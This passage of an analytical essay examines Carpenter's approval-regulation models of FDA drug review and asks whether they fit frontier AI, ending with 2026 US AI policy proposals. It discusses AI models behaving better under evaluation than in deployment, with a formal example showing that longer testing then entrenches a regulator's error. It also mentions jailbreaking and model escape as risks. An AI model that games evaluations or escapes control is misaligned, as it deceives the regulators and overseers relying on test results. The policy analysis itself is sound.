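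The opposite pattern after long development is the less intuitive prediction, but it has better support, with one statistically significant estimate in each test. The withdrawal estimate is only just significant, however, and its size is hard to believe. Carpenter and Ting calculate that an increase of one standard deviation in firm size is associated with a 9.0 percentage point reduction in errors, equal to 97 per cent of the sample's error rate. The tests also use different cut-offs between short and long development, so a drug with eight years of human testing counts as long in one and short in the other.

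Among smaller firms, none of the estimates differs significantly from zero. The model predicts this, but small and noisy samples would produce it too.

The regressions also give each firm its own baseline, so they compare drugs from the same firm at different points in its growth more than large firms with small ones. In the probit model, these baselines remove every firm that never had a foreign withdrawal, which is why the number of drugs drops from 151 to 45 in the sample with shorter development.

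If the reversal is real, a study that pools short and long development times could easily miss it, because the two effects would offset each other. Carpenter and Ting found no significant effect of firm size in their full sample. In their later study of review deadlines, Carpenter and colleagues found that a firm's number of earlier approvals did not predict withdrawals or new black box warnings at the 5 per cent level. These results are also consistent with firm size having no effect.

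Another difficulty is that the sample contains only approved drugs, whereas the model predicts errors as a share of applications. In the example, the regulator accepts strong and weak applications with one success at the same rate, so weak products make up 48 per cent of both applications and approvals. That share depends on k and the test record, not on either cost. Costs can affect the error rate among approved drugs only indirectly, by changing how many approvals come from each test record or from groups of products with a different share of strong ones. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that a richer analysis would account for the drugs that firms abandon. A direct test would also need the applications the FDA refused.

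### Faster review and fewer errors

For the submission cost, Carpenter and Ting used the 1992 user-fee law. They took it to have lowered that cost without changing the cost of experimentation, because review times fell after the law while the time spent on human trials did not. The law introduced a fee, but the fee was small compared with the value of the faster review it paid for. An application with clinical data cost $573,500 in fiscal 2004, and the FDA had estimated in 1992 that a company might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on the market.

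The fee has since grown to $4,600,753 for fiscal 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, although a small business may have it waived for its first application. The full fee is still less than half of what the FDA thought a month of sales was worth in 1992.

A slow review differs somewhat from the model's submission cost, however, because a firm pays that cost whether or not it succeeds but loses sales to a slow review only if the drug is eventually approved. Faster review thus resembles a larger reward for approval, which lowers the costs of both applying and testing relative to the reward. In the worked example, this would still reduce Type I errors because the submission cost has a much stronger effect than the testing cost.

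The model therefore predicts fewer Type I errors after 1992. Among large firms' drugs with under ten years of development, the law was associated with a withdrawal rate 13.1 percentage points lower (standard error 5.3), a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimates for the other three groups are not significant at that level. Two are negative, as predicted, and the third is for smaller firms' drugs with short development, where the model predicts no effect.

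Carpenter and Ting then looked at the full sample, using the change in approval times in the year each drug was submitted. As another measure of error, they counted a drug as a bad approval if it never entered five or more highly developed foreign markets, which was true of 2.9 per cent of the drugs. In the linear models, they used the 1992 law to predict the change in approval time.

| Measure of error | Model | Coefficient on change in approval time | Passes 5% level |
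|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign withdrawal | Probit | 0.170 (0.126) | No |
| Foreign withdrawal | Linear | 0.009 (0.009) | No |
| No foreign entry | Probit | 0.674 (0.195) | Yes |
| No foreign entry | Linear | 0.020 (0.006) | Yes |

All four coefficients are positive, so drugs submitted when reviews were getting faster had fewer apparent errors. Most people in the debate over the user-fee law had expected faster reviews to lead to more errors, and the studies of review deadlines did find more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. In GAO's older data, among drugs approved within four years, those that later showed serious risks had been reviewed faster, but GAO found no significant difference once it included the slower approvals.

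These findings can both be true because the studies make different comparisons. Carpenter and Ting compare years when reviews were getting faster or slower, while the deadline studies compare individual drugs by how far into the review the FDA approved them. The user-fee law could have discouraged doubtful applications overall and still caused the FDA to rush drugs whose reviews were close to a deadline.

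But the evidence for the first half of that account is thin. Both significant results depend on the measure of foreign entry, and a drug may be missing from a foreign market because its maker never applied there, which may be especially likely for small firms. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* compared American and European decisions on drugs for rare diseases. It found that small companies' FDA-approved drugs had 0.29 times the odds of European authorisation that large companies' drugs had. The small companies' drugs may have been weaker, or the companies may have lacked the money or staff to seek approval abroad.

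The standard errors in the linear models also leave out the uncertainty in the predicted approval times, so they may be too small. Any other change after 1992 that reduced regulatory errors could produce the same association. Carpenter and Ting mention one possibility, better methods of detecting a drug's hazards before approval.

They did not test the model's predictions about Type II errors because they lacked data on refused drugs. Some of that information has since become public. In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 of its complete response letters from 2020 to 2024, which explain why it withheld approval. That September it added 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly. It suspended publication in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company objected, then posted 14 new letters in July, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new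 drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026) reported.

Researchers could use the FDA's refusal letters to compare how often the agency refused applications from large and small firms after short and long development. They could also follow the drugs that later won approval to measure the delay. The letters give the FDA's reasons for a refusal, but those reasons do not show whether the refusal was a mistake. The letters also contain no information about drugs that firms chose not to submit.

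## Whether the models' assumptions hold for frontier AI

Carpenter wrote both models with drugs in mind. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, urged the US Senate to create an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI, and Carpenter took up the idea in a draft essay in January 2024. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell then set out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and asked whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meets them. They did not judge whether approval regulation is the best way to regulate drugs.

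### A product that stays the same

In both of Carpenter's models, the regulator approves the same product that the firm tested. The product's danger or quality never changes, so the regulator learns more about it from every test. Drugs roughly meet this condition because a drug's molecule stays the same. The law defines what counts as a new molecule, and thousands of patients may take the same one, which gives the FDA comparable cases to pool.

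An AI model is much easier to alter than a drug. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can change its behaviour, and so can the software that lets it use tools or carry out long tasks. Developers and their customers can make these changes after approval, and it is unclear which changes create a new product. If each change alters the danger μ, earlier tests become less informative and the regulator becomes less certain again.

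Reviewing every variant could overload the regulator, as Carpenter warns, but a narrow definition of the product would let some dangerous variants be released without review. He suggests that regulators agree on standard evaluations for a standard set of models and then adapt those evaluations to new variants.

Carpenter's models also count a product's harm to the public only after it is approved. Few people would want to steal an abandoned drug, but someone could steal the weights of an unreleased AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a veto over release would not prevent this. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run.

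### Firms that answer for their products

In the 2007 model, one firm knows the product, pays for the tests and decides whether to apply. In drug regulation, that firm is the "sponsor", the company that submits the application and is responsible for testing and manufacturing, even if another laboratory discovered the molecule. Sponsors have good reason to behave well with the FDA, because each new drug needs approval and new drugs tend to earn more than old ones.

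Responsibility for an AI model is often split. The developer trains it and knows most about it, but another company may build it into a service, choose the safeguards and monitor the users. That company may lack the expertise and information to test the model thoroughly. If the developer has published the weights, almost anyone can deploy the model. Prescribers and the courts help control how patients use approved drugs, but similar institutions for AI are at an early stage.

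Carpenter and Ezell reply that high costs may keep the industry concentrated. A few rich developers could afford compliance departments, and a regulator could get to know them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million, compared with $600,000 for the largest training investment in 2017. However, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and cheap modifications can add abilities to an existing model. Even if only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, many others may be able to produce a slightly less capable model that is still dangerous.

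### Tests the regulator can see and trust

Both of Carpenter's models assume that the regulator sees every test. Drug trials come close to meeting this assumption because a firm must register a drug with the FDA before testing it in people, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians also know about the trial. Firms comply less after approval. According to a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell, makers of drugs approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research five years after approval. The FDA could no longer block the launch once it had approved these drugs, which supports Carpenter's view that firms follow testing rules because the FDA can veto a drug.

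AI developers are often reluctant to share information about their models, and their documentation is inconsistent and incomplete. A developer could run many tests and report only the good results. In the 2007 model's worked example, a firm could hide one failure to make a weak product's expected quality look like 0.273 instead of 0.25.

Full access would not rule out a model behaving better in tests than in use. Carpenter and Ezell cite warnings from 2023 and 2024 that training might encourage this. A model can do it deliberately only if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises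 a test could behave differently in it, but will not necessarily do so.

A small change to the 2004 model, which is not in Carpenter's work, shows what would follow. Suppose a product's danger in use is μ, but under test it does less harm by an amount b. The harm observed by time t is then

X(t) = (μ − b)t + σz(t).

A regulator that does not know about b updates its estimate as before. On average, the estimate is

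w(t)m + [1 − w(t)](μ − b), where w(t) = S(t)/s.

As testing continues, the noise averages out and the weight on the prior, w(t), falls to zero, but the estimate converges on μ − b, so longer testing doesn't remove the error b.

In the earlier example, s = 4, σ² = 16 and m = 3. If δA is 2, μ is 2.5 and b is 1, a regulator that knew the true danger would refuse the product, because μ is greater than δA.

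| Length of testing | Variance the regulator believes remains | Average estimate if b = 0 | Average estimate if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.63 | 1.88 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 2.53 | 1.59 |

The gap between the two estimates widens from 0.5 to 0.94 because the regulator puts increasing weight on misleading tests. The estimate settles at 1.5 while the approval barrier rises towards 2, so the product is certain to win approval if the firm keeps testing. In the original model, a product this dangerous could win approval only through a lucky run of results. Here, more testing makes the Type I error more likely and makes the regulator more confident in its mistaken decision. If all of a developer's models share the same b, familiarity with that developer would also mislead the regulator.

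A regulator that suspected the problem could use a lower estimate, but more tests of the same kind would not show how much lower. If it believed that b varied independently across products with a variance of 1, more such tests could never reduce its variance for μ below 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8. It would need other evidence, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest studying models' internal workings and testing them in more realistic settings. Realistic tests solve this problem only if the model cannot recognise them as tests.

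### Harms that can be listed and counted

The 2004 model reduces danger to a single number, the harm a product does per unit of time. This is a tolerable simplification for drugs. Doctors know, for example, that many drugs can damage the liver, and they can measure the damage in one patient and count cases across thousands. Medicine took a century or more to develop this knowledge and these methods.

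Carpenter and Ezell think that perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI as the FDA approves drugs is the lack of comparable knowledge about AI. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. With AI, they may not even be able to list the events. Carpenter connects this problem to countable additivity, the rule that the probability of any one of several mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. But in standard probability theory, this rule applies to any set of events, however strange. An AI regulator's problem is lacking a list of the possible events and the evidence to assign them probabilities.

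Carpenter illustrates the missing numbers with a simple model from insurance, in which total harm by time t is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t).

N(t) is the number of incidents so far, and each Y is the cost of one. A regulator cannot estimate expected harm from the number of incidents alone, because a rare disaster may account for most of it. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary incident costs $3 million but one in every 1,000 costs $10 billion. The average cost is then about $13 million. The first 200 incidents would have an 82 per cent chance of including no disaster, in which case a regulator relying on them would estimate the average at $3 million.

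Even in this example, someone has already thought of the disaster. Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", the systematic description of harms that have not yet happened, to counter the tendency to treat the worst past harm as the worst possible one. Analysts might use war games or fiction to work out how an AI system could take over a power grid, then estimate the range of possible damage. He warns that regulators should not impose the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

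Testers already do a version of this called red-teaming, in which they try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to regulators' stress tests of banks and point out that both are limited to what testers can imagine. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Regulators could also measure a substitute for the harm they fear. In some fields, the FDA approves most or all new drugs on early indicators such as tumour growth, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Carpenter suggests that how easily a model can be "jailbroken", or made to bypass its safeguards, might play a similar role for AI. The comparison has an important weakness, because researchers can check whether tumour growth predicts later deaths but have no record of AI catastrophes to show whether jailbreaking predicts them.

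### Development that the regulator can detect

In both of Carpenter's formal models, a firm cannot sell without approval. Insurers, prescribers and drug enforcement agencies make this roughly true of medicines. An AI developer, however, might train or release a model without telling the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement the other great obstacle.

They reply that frontier training uses so much computing power that data-centre operators or officials may be able to detect it. Carpenter adds that rival developers could watch one another. These methods would work better for large training runs than for cheap modifications of an existing model. They may also fail if development moves to countries with weaker rules. Because the harm could spread across borders, international agreement probably matters more for AI than for drugs. However, competition between countries does not always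 weaken standards. Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States and later moved towards the American approach.

Carpenter and Ezell think policy could overcome some of these obstacles, and they write that "nothing in this section should be construed as an impossibility result." American drug regulators began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, and did not gain a general veto over new drugs until 1938. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and incident reports, which would help them learn what to measure and how often developers evade the rules. Carpenter expects early AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules because fewer institutions depend on the AI rules. But a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

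### What later theory changed

Later theorists relaxed several assumptions of the original models:

- **Consumer confidence.** Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, let consumers' confidence in products depend on the regulation itself.
- **Control of testing.** Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the approval process*, treat testing as a firm's costly attempt to persuade the regulator and compare arrangements that give each side more control.
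- **Approval rules.** McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and approval mechanisms*, asks what rule a regulator should commit to in advance when the firm runs the tests and may give up.
- **Withdrawal and liability.** Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, let learning continue after release, so that a bad product can leave the market, and compare this with making firms pay for harm.

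The possibility of withdrawal is especially relevant to AI because real use could reveal that a model behaved better in testing than it does in deployment. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. Withdrawal also comes too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

### The dispute over AI licensing

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would permit release under stated conditions and require continuing safety measures.

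According to the proposal, this is practical because few models would be large enough to qualify and developers already build them in similar stages. It would also give the government information that only developers now have, and control over training would address theft, which a veto over release does not. But the main challenges listed in *Certified Safe* include writing a complete set of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them, which Carpenter and Ezell consider the hardest parts of approval regulation to transfer to AI.

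The R Street Institute's 2023 paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues against a new agency because AI is used in every industry, so a single agency would end up regulating the whole economy, while existing agencies already understand fields such as medicine and transport. A scheme limited to a few frontier models would partly avoid this objection, but it would still face another, that companies update their systems weekly or even daily and a formal review may be out of date before it ends.

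R Street also predicts capture, because established developers could help write rules that raise their rivals' costs. The history of drug regulation offers limited reassurance, because established drug companies fought the laws of 1938 and 1962, whereas Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has publicly supported approval regulation for frontier AI. His support does not prove capture, since a developer may sincerely fear the technology.

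The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that officials could use AI approval to punish companies they dislike. It opposes an FDA-style process but considers informal government pressure worse, because in a formal process officials at least have to give technical reasons and answer to Congress.

### Who must prove what

US drug law places the burden of proof on the firm, so a drug stays off the market when there is doubt, which makes Type II errors more likely. American AI policy and proposals in 2026 mostly start from the opposite default, that a model can be released when there is doubt.

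The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it.

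The order does not require developers to test anything, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. It therefore lacks both elements of approval regulation. A developer can release a model without proving it is safe, which favours Type I errors.

The government has nevertheless stopped a release by other means. According to Cato, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable returned weeks later with new safeguards. Cato calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The controls worked much like a veto, but without compulsory tests or a public standard. Developers that do not know what evidence would satisfy the government have less reason to produce it.

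Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, relies more on testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

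The Commerce Department could then ask a judge to block the model, as Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. The bill would allow a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

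The draft bill combines testing with a power to go to court, but it is not approval regulation, because a developer would not need the government's consent to release an AI model. An unsure regulator in the 2004 model withholds approval, whereas an unsure government under the draft bill may be unable to prove its case. The AI model then stays available, so the default again favours Type I errors.

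*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

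In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He rejects a general pause but proposes required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in companies. He also wants speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole. The testing would be compulsory, as approval regulation requires. Speed limits could add a form of veto if developers needed the government's consent before a training run. Which error the veto would favour depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to show that a training run was safe, as *Certified Safe* proposes, the government would block runs whose safety was uncertain, making Type II errors more likely. If the government had to show that a run was dangerous,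 those uncertain runs would go ahead and Type I errors would be more likely.
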